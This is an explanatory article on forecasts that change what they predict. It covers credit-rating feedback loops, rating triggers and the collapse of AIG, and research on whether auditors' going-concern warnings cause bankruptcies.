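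A sudden jump in a company's actual risk can rule out every correct forecast only if the jump is downwards. A rating trigger may make the risk leap from 20% to 70% when the company's rating falls one notch, but an upward leap like this still leaves a correct forecast. The curve of actual risk against published risk starts at or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, and ends at or below it, and only a downward jump can take it across without touching. So when higher forecasts frighten lenders and raise the risk, there is always at least one correct number to publish, and perhaps several. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, makes the related point that only self-defeating reactions make prediction harder. That is true if the aim is just to be right, but if 5% and 80% would both be correct, the choice between them matters a lot to the company.

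### How realistic is continuity?

Most of the published criticism of the 1954 results concerns the assumption of continuity. Harel collects several objections. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can only get 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so the outcome can't vary smoothly. Newspapers round poll results. Shops charge $39.99 because shoppers treat $40 as a different kind of price. Henshel (1995) made the pricing objection in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, and even suggested that the theorem might be logically perfect but apply to nothing.

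Rounding is a minor objection unless readers respond very sharply to the forecast. If the forecaster in the three-point example has to round 37.14% to 37%, the true risk is 36.9%, an error too small to matter. The rescue example is more serious because the forecast there is wrong by at least 10 points, however precisely she writes the number.

Even so, uncertainty can smooth out a jump. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the minister will act at some threshold between 45% and 55%, with every value equally likely. The chance of a rescue then rises gradually as the forecast goes up, and g falls in a straight line from 60% to 10% over that range, with a fixed point at 47.5%. If she published 47.5% for many such companies, a quarter would get a rescue and 47.5% of all the companies would default.

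She won't find that number by trial and error, though. If she publishes 48%, the risk is 45%. If she then corrects her forecast to 45%, the risk is 60%, and her later corrections alternate between 60% and 10% forever. Grunberg and Modigliani made a similar point in 1965, when they replied that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood their theorem. He had taken it to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting her forecast eventually reaches a correct one, provided the corrections converge. They replied that a correct forecast can exist even if the corrections never lead to it, but the forecaster then has to work it out in advance.

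### What the forecaster has to know

Finding the correct forecast in advance requires knowing g, which is a much stronger requirement than continuity. For a real company, anyone can observe only one point on the curve, the outcome that followed the published forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must also know how much readers will believe her, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone finding it.

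Which forecasts can be correct depends on how much lenders believe the forecaster. Suppose the lenders to the company with three fixed points start out thinking that the risk is 5%. An obscure newsletter publishes 80%, and the lenders move only halfway towards it. They behave as if the forecast were 42.5%, so the true risk is 47% and the newsletter is wrong. The only correct forecast it could publish is 5%. Even a forecast of 100% would raise the risk only to 66%. A famous analyst whom the lenders believe completely could publish 80% and be right.

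The same arithmetic applies if two forecasters whom the lenders trust equally publish 5% and 80% on the same day. If the lenders act on the average, the risk is again 47% and both forecasts are wrong. Two conflicting forecasts can't both be right once both are public, because there is only one true probability. Each forecaster therefore has to predict what the others will publish as well as how the lenders will react. The 1954 argument doesn't cover this because it has a single forecaster.

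Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Lenders in a run are trackers. An owner who puts in money only when he expects nobody else to is closer to a hermit. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, so the main obstacle for a forecaster facing trackers is her credibility. If there are enough hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one without knowing how much people believe it. But the model is less useful for companies, because it has people revise their expectations after each mistake, and companies don't usually default often enough for anyone to learn that way.

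Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that if a forecaster knows the average reaction to her forecast but not the exact one, her best forecast will be wrong on average, even if her only aim is to minimize squared error. Suppose a company will be 100 million short of cash next year unless its managers cut spending, and they are equally likely to ignore the forecast or to cut spending by the whole predicted shortfall. If she predicts 67 million, the shortfall will be either 100 million or 33 million, so her forecast is right on average. If she predicts 60 million, the shortfall will be either 100 million or 40 million, so her forecast is 10 million too low on average. But her average squared error falls from about 1,110 to 1,000, because a lower forecast leads to a smaller reaction and so a less variable outcome.

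Economists usually interpret persistent errors in one direction as a sign that the forecaster is irrational or considers those errors less harmful than errors in the other direction. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu argue that neither conclusion necessarily follows when people act on the forecast. They suggest this may be why the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts were too high for some years and too low for others.

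Some reactions may be impossible to predict at all. Harel argues that a creative response, such as an engineer inventing a way to deflect an asteroid after a physicist has predicted its impact, leaves the forecaster with no reaction function g. The financial equivalent would be a new kind of funding deal that nobody had thought of before the warning. Harel admits that people also do unpredictable things without a forecast, so this is partly a problem for private predictions too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

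### Being right on average

Later researchers have found two ways to handle cases where no single forecast would remain correct once published. The simpler one, proposed in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), is to publish a conditional forecast. For the company that may get a rescue, "a 60% chance of failure without a rescue and 10% with one" is correct whatever the minister decides.

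The other option is to settle for being right on average over many cases. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find it. He shows that a forecaster can learn to match outcomes on average, even if the reaction jumps and she doesn't know g, as long as she sees many cases and may choose her forecasts partly at random. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. This might suit a rating agency that covers thousands of companies better than an analyst writing about one.

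Suppose there are 100 companies like the one that gets a rescue only if the forecast is above 50%. The forecaster publishes 50% for 80 of them, chosen at random, and 50.1% for the other 20. About 48 of the 80 default. The other 20 all get rescues, and about two of them default. In total, about 50 of the 100 default. Anyone who checks all her forecasts of about 50% together will find them accurate, although no company's true risk was 50%.

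Perdomo doesn't recommend being satisfied with this. He shows that forecasts can pass every such check and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, and in this example a lender can't use them to predict which companies will default. The forecasts are also bad for the companies. If the forecaster had published 60% for all 100, every company would have got its rescue and only about ten would have defaulted, but her forecasts would have looked badly wrong.

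## Do credit ratings change a company's chance of default?

Credit ratings probably have more power to change what they predict than any other forecast about a company, because contracts and regulations refer to them. After a downgrade, a bank may have to hold more capital against its loan to the company, and the company may owe more interest, even if both think the downgrade is wrong.

### How a rating takes effect

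The most important line on the rating scale separates investment grade (BBB− and above) from speculative grade, or "junk" (BB+ and below). *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) lists several ways a downgrade can hurt a company. Regulations and fund rules stop some banks and pension funds from investing in its debt. Other banks and insurers can still lend to it but have to hold more capital against the loans. Customers and staff may become wary. Many contracts also contain rating triggers, which can raise the interest rate or require repayment or collateral after a downgrade.

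Most rating triggers in bank loans are mild. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) examines the 900 billion dollar market for loans whose interest depends only on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Walt Disney took out a 2.25 billion dollar credit line of this kind. It had to pay 0.13 percentage points above a benchmark rate if its rating was A or A+, 0.14 at A−, and at most 0.30 if it fell to BBB− or below. A cut from A to A− would have cost Disney up to 225,000 dollars a year. The median cost of a downgrade for companies in the sample was 520,000 dollars a year, which few of them would notice.

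Triggers that demand repayment or collateral are much more dangerous, because the company has to find the whole sum at once. Triggers of some kind are common. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having them, according to *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011).

### A downgrade that justifies itself

Manso (2013) models how a company's credit rating and its risk of default affect each other. The company's cash flow varies, and the interest on its debt rises when its rating falls. Its owners keep paying through some bad years if they expect better ones, but default once cash flow drops below a certain level. Higher interest makes them default sooner. The rating agency is unbiased and only wants each grade to match a certain risk of default. If the owners are going to default sooner, the agency has to lower the rating to stay accurate, which raises the interest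 again.

A simplified example shows how this works. A company owes 1,000 million and defaults if its earnings for the year don't cover its interest. Its earnings are equally likely to be anything between 52 million and 152 million. At a BBB rating it pays 60 million in interest, so its risk of default is the chance of earning between 52 and 60 million, which is 8%. The table gives the same calculation for each rating, and repeats it for the case in which the company has lost a customer and expects to earn 3 million less. (Real default rates for these grades are much lower.)

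| Rating | Default risk the grade stands for | Interest, in millions | Actual risk before losing the customer | Actual risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | under 10% | 60 | 8% | 11% |
| BB | 10% to 20% | 70 | 18% | 21% |
| B | 20% to 40% | 85 | 33% | 36% |
| CCC | over 40% | 110 | 58% | 61% |

Before the company loses the customer, the actual risk at each rating falls within the range the rating stands for, so all four ratings are accurate and each is a fixed point.

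Losing the customer raises the company's risk of default to 11%, which is too high for a BBB rating. The agency cuts the rating to BB, which raises the company's interest to 70 million and its risk to 21%, too high for BB. The agency cuts again to B, which raises interest to 85 million and the risk to 36%. That risk fits a B rating, so the downgrades stop. The company has fallen six notches on S&P's scale because it expects to earn 3 million less. If its interest had stayed at 60 million, its risk would have risen only from 8% to 11%, so the downgrades added the other 25 percentage points. The B rating is accurate, but if the agency had tolerated an error of one percentage point and left the rating at BBB, the risk would have stayed at 11%.

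In Manso's model, too, a small shock can eliminate the lenient ratings and leave only the harsh ones. Standard and Poor's called this kind of fall in ratings a "credit-cliff dynamic". But whether a company has more than one accurate rating policy depends on how its earnings behave. If a bad year lowers all expected future earnings in proportion, as many standard models of debt assume, Manso finds that there is always exactly one. If earnings tend to return to a normal level, there can be several. In his example, bankruptcy destroys a fifth of the company's value. The expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of that value under the harshest accurate policy and close to zero under the most lenient. The evidence he cites suggests that company earnings do tend to return to normal, so the problem isn't just theoretical.

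### Which accurate rating should an agency choose?

Rating agencies have changed their minds about whether to count rating triggers against a company in advance. In December 2001, just after the collapse of Enron, an energy company with several rating triggers, Standard and Poor's explained in a report that it didn't usually do so. "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense", it wrote. But ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate, because two otherwise identical companies will default at different times if only one of them has triggers. Moody's announced in 2002 that it would test whether companies could survive their triggers. In 2004, Standard and Poor's republished its report with a correction accepting that triggers could affect a rating in advance.

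Manso thinks such a test can lead an agency to choose the lowest rating that would prove accurate. For the company in the example, the test would assume a rating of CCC and find a 58% risk of default. A published CCC rating would then be accurate, but it would itself cause 50 of those 58 percentage points. He suggests agencies should care about accuracy first and the borrower's survival second. A small fee from the borrower could give them this incentive, since an agency keeps collecting it only while the borrower survives. Critics usually see such fees as a source of bias.

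When two agencies disagree, the outcome can also depend on which rating the loan contract uses. Suppose one agency rates the company BBB and another rates it B before it loses the customer. If the contract uses the lower rating, the company pays 85 million, its risk of default is 33%, and the harsher agency is right. If the contract uses the higher rating, the company pays 60 million, its risk is 8%, and the more lenient agency is right. If the contract uses the average, the company pays 70 million, its risk is 18%, and both agencies are wrong. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

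Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) take a more favourable view in *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, arguing that ratings can help lenders and companies settle on the good outcome. In their model, a company chooses between a safe project and a risky one based on what lenders expect.

For example, a company borrows 100 for one of two projects. The safe one returns 126 for certain. The risky one returns 130 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 104. Lenders want to get back 100 on average. If they expect the safe project, they ask for 100, and the owners choose it because it leaves them 26, while the risky one would leave them 24 on average. If lenders expect the risky project, they ask for 125, and the owners choose it because it leaves them 4 on average, while the safe one would leave them 1. The lenders' expectation is correct in both cases. But if enough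 lenders ask for only 100 from any company with a good rating, a good rating leads the owners to choose the safe project, which makes the rating accurate.

Boot and colleagues also consider credit watch, the procedure by which an agency announces that it is reviewing a rating. They see it as an implicit contract between agency and company that gives managers a reason to fix the problem before a downgrade. Agencies have since made part of this arrangement explicit. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025) examined over 20,000 S&P credit reports from 2008 to 2020 and found that 75% of reports now include thresholds based on financial ratios. A company that knows which debt ratio would lead to a downgrade can try to avoid reaching it, so the warning may prevent the downgrade.

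Both models allow several accurate ratings, and they differ mainly in that Manso's company can't change its business, so a harsh rating only makes bankruptcy more likely. Manso accepts that harsh ratings could be better if owners could respond by investing differently. In a laboratory experiment, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu compared markets with and without a rating agency. Ratings worked mainly by changing what investors believed about other investors, and generous ratings helped them coordinate and improved the results. The experiment supports the favourable view, but it had none of the triggers and regulations that make real downgrades harmful.

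Real agencies hesitate when a downgrade would hurt the borrower. Herpfer and Maturana found that for each one-standard-deviation increase in the extra interest a downgrade would trigger, the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points a quarter, about 26% of the average. They think agencies are protecting paying clients rather than trying to avoid causing defaults, as Manso recommends. The hesitation was strongest for the most profitable clients, and it was just as present for companies far from the investment-grade line, where a downgrade does less damage. Among companies with the same rating, those whose interest would rise more after a downgrade were closer to default, so their ratings were too generous, whereas the lenient agency in Manso's model is always accurate. The pattern persisted from 2001 to 2016, even after the agencies settled with the US government over inflated ratings.

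### AIG's collateral calls

The best-known case of triggers causing trouble is American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about a trillion dollars of assets. Its AIG Financial Products unit sold credit default swaps, contracts that insure the buyer against losses on a bond or similar security. Many of the insured securities depended on American mortgages. The contracts required AIG to hand over collateral in certain circumstances, including when AIG itself was downgraded. When AIG lost its top rating in 2005, it had to post $1.16 billion in collateral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*.

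By 6 August 2008, AIG had posted 16.5 billion dollars in collateral, according to a ProPublica timeline. AIG warned that month that further downgrades could let the other parties to its contracts demand over 14 billion more, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008). On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Moody's cut AIG's rating by two notches, from Aa3 to A2, and S&P cut it by three, from AA− to A−. ProPublica puts the resulting collateral demand at 14.5 billion dollars. S&P gave AIG's reduced ability to meet collateral demands as one reason for its cut, which then increased those demands. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to 85 billion dollars in return for nearly 80% of its shares.

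The downgrades were only part of the problem. AIG had also been lending out bonds that belonged to its life insurance companies, taking cash as security and investing much of it in mortgage securities. The borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back at short notice, whether or not AIG was downgraded. AIG paid back 5.2 billion dollars on that Monday alone, according to McDonald and Paulson's *AIG in Hindsight* (2015). The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the rescue for the US Congress, reported demands of about 24 billion between 12 and 30 September. McDonald and Paulson think that fear of further downgrades made the borrowers withdraw their cash faster, so ratings probably contributed to this run too.

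McDonald and Paulson estimate that AIG also lost at least 21 billion dollars on securities lending and over 30 billion on the swaps. AIG's executives said the mortgage investments would pay in full if the company could hold them long enough, which would have meant that it was only short of cash. McDonald and Paulson checked the securities' performance up to October 2014 and found that some had suffered permanent losses. They conclude that AIG had problems with both liquidity and solvency.

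A New York insurance regulator told the Congressional Oversight Panel that securities lending alone would not have made AIG's insurance companies insolvent, because they and the parent company had enough assets. The panel objected that this assumed the parent didn't need those assets for its credit default swaps.

If the agencies had left AIG's ratings alone on 15 September, it would have needed 14.5 billion dollars less that week. It would still have faced most of the other withdrawals while holding mortgage securities that the Federal Reserve's rescue vehicle later bought for 20.5 billion dollars, about half their face value. So the triggers probably brought AIG's collapse forward by days or weeks rather than causing it. They may also have hastened the rescue. PropertyCasualty360 (2008), an insurance trade publication, reported that the downgrades increased the pressure on the Federal Reserve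 to arrange its loan.

### When the rating changes but the company doesn't

Downgrades nearly always come with bad news about the company, as AIG's did, which makes it hard to tell what effect the rating itself has. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which a rating changed for reasons unrelated to the borrower.

Almeida and colleagues used the fact that rating agencies rarely rate a company above its own government, a practice called the sovereign ceiling. When an agency downgrades a government, it often downgrades companies with the same rating, while companies rated slightly lower keep their ratings. The researchers compared 73 companies rated at or above their government with similar companies rated below it in the same country and year. They matched the two groups on size, debt, cash, investment, government ownership and several other measures.

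In the year of the downgrade, the 73 companies cut their investment from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, a drop of 8.9 percentage points, while the comparison companies cut theirs by 2.6 points. After correcting for the remaining differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the downgrade reduced investment by 8.9 points. Yields on the 73 companies' bonds also rose more than yields on the comparison companies' bonds. Weaker business probably doesn't explain these changes, because the companies at the ceiling were the better credit risks.

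The main limit on this result is that most of the government downgrades happened around financial crises, when companies had few other sources of money, so the effect may be smaller in normal times. The sample is also small. The researchers found signs that downgrades did more harm when they changed how much capital banks had to hold, but they warn that 73 companies are too few to be confident about this.

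Adelino and Ferreira (2014) applied the same method to banks. Banks at the ceiling cut their lending and raised their loan rates more than similar banks below it. They did so for foreign borrowers too, so weak demand for loans at home is unlikely to be the cause. A bank's downgrade can therefore affect companies that borrow from it, even if their own ratings haven't changed.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, tested the effect of regulation more directly. In February 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the ratings of a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, for use in rules about which bonds investors may hold. Approval changed the legal weight of Dominion's ratings but gave investors no new information about the companies. Bond yields then moved towards the level that Dominion's ratings implied.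 A company's cost of debt fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which Dominion's rating was higher than the other agencies' ratings.

The effect came mostly from companies that Dominion rated more highly than the other agencies did, so the study is good evidence that a better official rating makes borrowing cheaper, but weaker evidence about the damage from a worse one. A change in the yield on a company's existing bonds does not change what the company pays until it borrows again.

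Other studies also suggest that ratings affect what companies pay to borrow. *Managing for Ratings* reports that when S&P changed its rating criteria for reasons unrelated to the companies' finances, the companies it upgraded paid lower yields, issued more debt relative to equity and invested more. Manso cites a study by Kliger and Sarig of Moody's 1982 decision to split its grades into finer steps, so that an A company became A1, A2 or A3. Yields fell for companies placed in the higher steps and rose for those placed in the lower ones.

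### Do downgrades cause defaults?

These natural experiments measured borrowing costs and investment rather than defaults, which are too rare to study in the same way. About 1.3% of large American companies default in an average year. At that rate, about one of Almeida's 73 companies would default in a year. If a downgrade added three percentage points to their risk, about three would default, and the difference could easily be chance.

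Carvalho, Laux and Pereira (2014), in *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating Announcements?*, tried to measure the effect on defaults directly. Using 109,767 yearly records of non-financial American companies from 1990 onwards, they compared downgraded companies with others that had similar accounts and share prices. They estimate that falling from investment grade to speculative grade raises the chance of default within a year by at least 3 percentage points. For companies already at speculative grade that fell to B+ or lower, the estimate is at least 12 points.

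These effects are large, but the method can't separate the damage a downgrade does from what the agency knew. Agencies meet managers privately. If an agency learns that a company is about to lose its main contract, the company may look just like its match on paper and still be much more likely to default. The estimated effect of the downgrade would then wrongly include that extra risk. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The size of their estimates is also some reason for concern, because allowing for the companies' finances removed little of the 3.6-point gap in default risk between companies that had fallen to speculative grade and those that hadn't.

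The agencies' reluctance to downgrade may inflate the estimate further. If they put off downgrades that would cost a client money, the companies they do downgrade will tend to be those whose problems they can no longer overlook.

The evidence that ratings change borrowing costs and investment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they cause defaults. More expensive debt must make some defaults more likely, but the size of the effect depends on how close the company is to failing. An extra 0.39 percentage points of interest costs the company in the example 3.9 million a year. This would raise its default risk from 8% to about 12%, which is high enough for it to lose its BBB rating and for the loop to start. A company that owes the same amount but never earns less than 200 million would pay the extra 3.9 million and stay in business.

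## Do auditors' warnings cause bankruptcies?

Auditors' warnings probably cause some bankruptcies, but estimates of how many depend heavily on how much private information researchers assume auditors have. An American company that receives a warning is about fifteen times as likely to file for bankruptcy within a year as one that doesn't. But auditors warn the companies in the worst trouble, and they see confidential documents that lenders and researchers never see.

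### What happens after a warning

American auditing standards require an auditor who has substantial doubt that a client can stay in business for the next twelve months to issue a going concern opinion and explain the reasons in the audit report. A listed company must then disclose the opinion in its annual filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Geiger and Kumas (2018), in *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors*, point out that the opinion is officially not a prediction of failure, although investors generally read it as a sign that the company may fail.

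Managers are rarely surprised by the opinion, because they have usually spent a long time negotiating with the auditor over it. Auditors are not allowed to publish what they learn during an audit, so the public finds out about it mainly through the opinion.

Lenders may respond to a going concern opinion by withdrawing credit lines or charging more, according to *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?* (Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The paper cites research by Chen, He, Ma and Stice, who found that loan contracts often contain covenants (conditions the borrower agrees to) that automatically raise the interest rate after such an opinion. These covenants work like the rating triggers in bank loans. S&P also tends to downgrade companies after an opinion, so one warning can lead to another. Chen and colleagues found that interest rates, loan lengths and covenants differed depending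 on whether the auditor cited trouble with financing, trouble with operations or something else.

Since 2016, managers of American companies have also had to assess whether their company can survive and to disclose any substantial doubt. They don't always agree with the auditor. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* gives the example of the retailer Sears, whose managers disclosed substantial doubt while its auditor, Deloitte, issued a standard opinion. Sears later filed for bankruptcy. Such cases make recent data harder to interpret, because a company without an auditor's warning may still have published its own.

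### Skill or harm?

Papakostas and colleagues collected 20,773 yearly records of listed American companies from 2000 to 2014. Auditors issued going concern opinions in 1,535 of them, and 282 of those companies (18.4%) filed for bankruptcy within a year. Of the 19,238 without an opinion, 240 (1.2%) filed. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) reports a similar bankruptcy rate, 16.8%, for 2,921 first-time going concern opinions from 1999 to 2015.

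Four in five of the companies that received a warning did not file for bankruptcy within the year. Some may have filed later, found a buyer or renegotiated their debts, and others recovered. Whether these warnings count as false alarms depends on how they are scored. Auditors gave no warning about 46% of the companies that went bankrupt.

The gap between 18.4% and 1.2% could come from the auditors' skill or from the harm their warnings do. Suppose 1,000 companies have identical published accounts. Auditors warn 100 of them, and 18 of those fail, along with 11 of the other 900. If the auditors knew nothing beyond the accounts, the 100 were no different from the rest, so only about one of them would have failed without a warning, and the warnings caused about 17 failures. But suppose the auditors had read letters in which banks refused to renew the loans of those 18 companies. All 18 might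 have failed anyway, in which case the warnings caused none of the failures. A researcher who has only the accounts and the list of bankruptcies would see the same numbers in both cases.

Comparing warned companies with similar ones doesn't solve this. In *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications*, Myers, Shipman and colleagues (2018) matched newly warned companies with others that had similar profitability, debt and signs of distress. About 9.0% of the warned companies went bankrupt, against 0.5% of their matches. The researchers concluded that the matches were much healthier than they appeared in public data, which leave out information such as broken loan conditions, supply problems and managers' plans for recovery. They stopped looking for a comparison group of unwarned companies. But someone who believes that warnings cause bankruptcies could read the same 8.5-point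 gap as proof.

### Estimating the inducement effect

Because the data can't show how much auditors know, Papakostas and colleagues calculate the inducement effect under several assumptions about that knowledge.

They give each company a hidden score for whatever the auditor knows that the public doesn't. A score of zero means the auditor has found nothing important. A higher score means worse news, and raises both the chance of a warning and the chance that the company fails. They first use a machine-learning method, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, to estimate how often each kind of company gets a warning, goes bankrupt, or both. The estimates use about twenty characteristics, including debt, cash, share price, credit rating and how long the auditor has worked for the company.

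For each kind of company, this gives them three independent numbers: the chance of a warning followed by bankruptcy, of a warning without bankruptcy, and of bankruptcy without a warning. From these they work out three unknowns, which are how readily the auditor warns, how likely the company is to fail with a warning, and how likely it is to fail without one. They have to assume how widely the hidden scores vary, because three numbers can't also determine a fourth unknown.

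The simplest assumption is that the scores follow a bell curve centered on zero. Suppose a company's risk of bankruptcy would be 2.3% if the auditor had found nothing important, but the auditor's private news about it is worse than at 84% of companies. Its risk is then 2.9% if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, 6.7% if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 15.9% if it is 1. Papakostas and colleagues also tried lopsided curves, and others in which the auditor usually has no private news but occasionally has something dramatic. The table gives their results, averaged over every company in the data. The risk ratio is the chance of bankruptcy with a warning divided by the chance without one.

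| What auditors know privately | Average risk ratio | 95% interval | Average rise in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little (standard deviation 0.1) | 111 | 40 to 279 | 10.0 |
| A moderate amount (0.5) | 33.9 | 12 to 92 | 4.1 |
| A lot (1) | 4.1 | 1.8 to 9.8 | 0.7 |
| Mostly bad news, some of it very bad | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Mostly good news | 27.8 | 9.7 to 75 | 2.8 |
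| Usually nothing, with dramatic news equally likely to be good or bad | 24.4 | 8.4 to 64 | 2.3 |
| Usually nothing, with dramatic news that is mostly bad | 25.6 | 8.1 to 72 | 2.5 |

The estimated effect of a warning ranges from raising the risk of bankruptcy by half to multiplying it by 111. The kind of private news affects the estimate as well as the amount. The scores in the fourth and fifth rows vary by similar amounts, but the estimate is 1.5 if the news is mostly bad and 27.8 if it is mostly good. Which is more realistic is a matter of judgement. Managers usually publish good news quickly and delay bad news for as long as they can, so an auditor's private information is probably worse than the public record on average, which favours the low estimates. But auditors also see private rescue plans and half-finished deals with lenders, which can be good news.

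The large ratios are less alarming than they look because they come partly from healthy companies. Under the second assumption, a warning would have raised Apple's risk of bankruptcy in 2001 from about 0.1% to 2.4%. Apple's average ratio is 247, but no auditor would have issued that warning. The ratios are smaller for companies that did receive one. Papakostas and colleagues estimate that a warning in 2009 raised the video rental chain Blockbuster's risk from 2.9% to 10.7%, though it didn't file for bankruptcy within the year. For the theme park company Six Flags, which received a warning in the same year and did file, they estimate a rise from 3.7% to 5.2%.

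The estimated rise in bankruptcy risk was greatest for larger companies with a lot of debt and an S&P rating. If auditors have moderate private information, a warning would raise these companies' average risk from 7.3% to 19.3%. Papakostas and colleagues find this reassuring because automatic interest increases and rating downgrades would hurt these companies most, and the method was not set up to look for them. This is some evidence that the effect is real, but a rise measured in percentage points also tends to be larger where the risk is already high.

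They conclude that warnings cause at least some bankruptcies, and that auditors' private information would have to be extreme to rule this out. That seems a little too confident. To explain by itself the whole gap that Myers and colleagues found between 9.0% and 0.5%, private information would have to be about 35 times as common among warned companies as among the others, and make bankruptcy about 35 times as likely. But 35 times 0.5% is only about 18%. A company whose bank has privately refused to renew its main loan may well face a higher risk than that, and its auditor is very likely to issue a warning.

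### Companies saved by a warning

Papakostas and colleagues also assume that a warning can never reduce a company's risk of bankruptcy, which they call an "uncontroversial belief", so their estimated risk ratio can't fall below 1, whatever the data. The lowest interval in the table, 1.1 to 2.5, stays above 1 partly for this reason, so it is weaker evidence of harm than it appears.

The assumption that warnings never save a company is doubtful, because a warning can also be self-defeating. Suppose that out of 100 warned companies, ten fail because of the warning and six others survive because of it. The net effect is four more failures, so a researcher who made this assumption would conclude that the warnings had caused only four. If they had instead caused six failures and prevented ten, the researcher would find no effect at best.

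When Papakostas and colleagues tried a more conventional statistical model without this restriction, it estimated negative effects for some companies, meaning that a warning would have made them less likely to go bankrupt. They consider these estimates unreasonable and see avoiding them as an advantage of their own method. They may be right, since the conventional model relies on rigid assumptions and can be unstable in small samples. But a self-defeating forecast would also produce negative effects, so a method that rules them out can't detect one.

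### Other countries and crises

Other studies mostly find that companies with going concern opinions go bankrupt more often than similar companies without them. Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions*, tried to separate how much the opinions predict bankruptcy from how much they cause it. Accounting researchers cite the paper as evidence that opinions hasten bankruptcy, but it adds little independent support because three of its four researchers also worked on the 2021 study, which used similar company characteristics.

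Belgium has a different system, in which companies rely more on loans than on shares. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect*, published in 2003, reports that going-concern opinions significantly increase the probability of bankruptcy there. This fits the idea that warnings lead to failure mainly through lenders, but Belgian auditors also know more than the public does, so their opinions may partly predict bankruptcies rather than cause them.

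If warnings cause bankruptcies by frightening lenders, their effect should be strongest when lenders are already frightened. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (Gleason, Nagle and colleagues, 2022) compared American companies that received these warnings with similarly distressed companies that didn't, in two crises. The gap in bankruptcies widened around 2002, the year of the corporate governance scandals and of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on auditing, but not in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when credit was scarce.

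This counts against the simplest version of the lender story. Banks in 2008 may have cut off distressed companies whether or not an auditor had warned about them, so a warning made little difference. Auditors may also have changed more than lenders did in 2002. If new rules and the fear of lawsuits led auditors to warn different companies, the gap could have widened even if each warning did no more harm than before.

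Several studies have tested only whether going concern opinions help to predict failure, not whether they cause it. Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020), in *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*, found that the opinions improve the predictions of models that already use other information. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) covers American companies from 1992 to 2018. It found that companies with opinions were 20% to 56% more likely to go bankrupt, after allowing for accounts, share prices and investment analysts' forecasts. These results probably reflect auditors' skill to a large extent, but warnings may also cause some of the failures, since a warning that causes failures would also help to predict them.

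### Investors who sell before the warning

Investors often seem to know that an opinion is coming. Huang and Yu (2019), in *Does the market know?*, found that in the 30 days before an opinion, shares in companies about to receive one returned 9.98% less than shares in similarly distressed companies. Short sellers also became more active in the days before publication. Weak profits, poor cash flow, falling share prices and delays in filing accounts all helped to predict an opinion.

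Large investors start even earlier. Geiger and Kumas studied the daily trades of a group of American institutions, such as fund managers, in 420 companies that received a first opinion between 2002 and 2010. From nine to seven months before the opinion, the institutions bought about as much as they sold. They became net sellers six months before it and remained so until three months after. Part of this selling was a reaction to the companies' general financial distress. The institutions began selling more heavily than they did in distressed companies that never received an opinion only two months before.

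Publishing a warning might not tell investors much if they can see it coming, and share price reactions support this. Auditors issue most new warnings at the same time as the company announces its earnings, which are usually very poor. To separate the effects of the two, Myers and colleagues looked at warnings that came out after the earnings, and compared earnings announcements with and without a warning attached. With both methods, the extra fall in the share price was much smaller than earlier research had suggested and statistically weak. Investors seemed to learn more about the risk of bankruptcy from what managers said in the earnings announcement.

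This makes it less likely that an opinion does great harm by surprising people, but opinions could still do harm in other ways. A covenant that raises the interest rate after an opinion does so even if everyone expected the opinion. Shareholders may also have sold in advance because they expected lenders to react badly. In that case, part of the damage comes before publication, and a researcher who measures only the days around publication will miss it.

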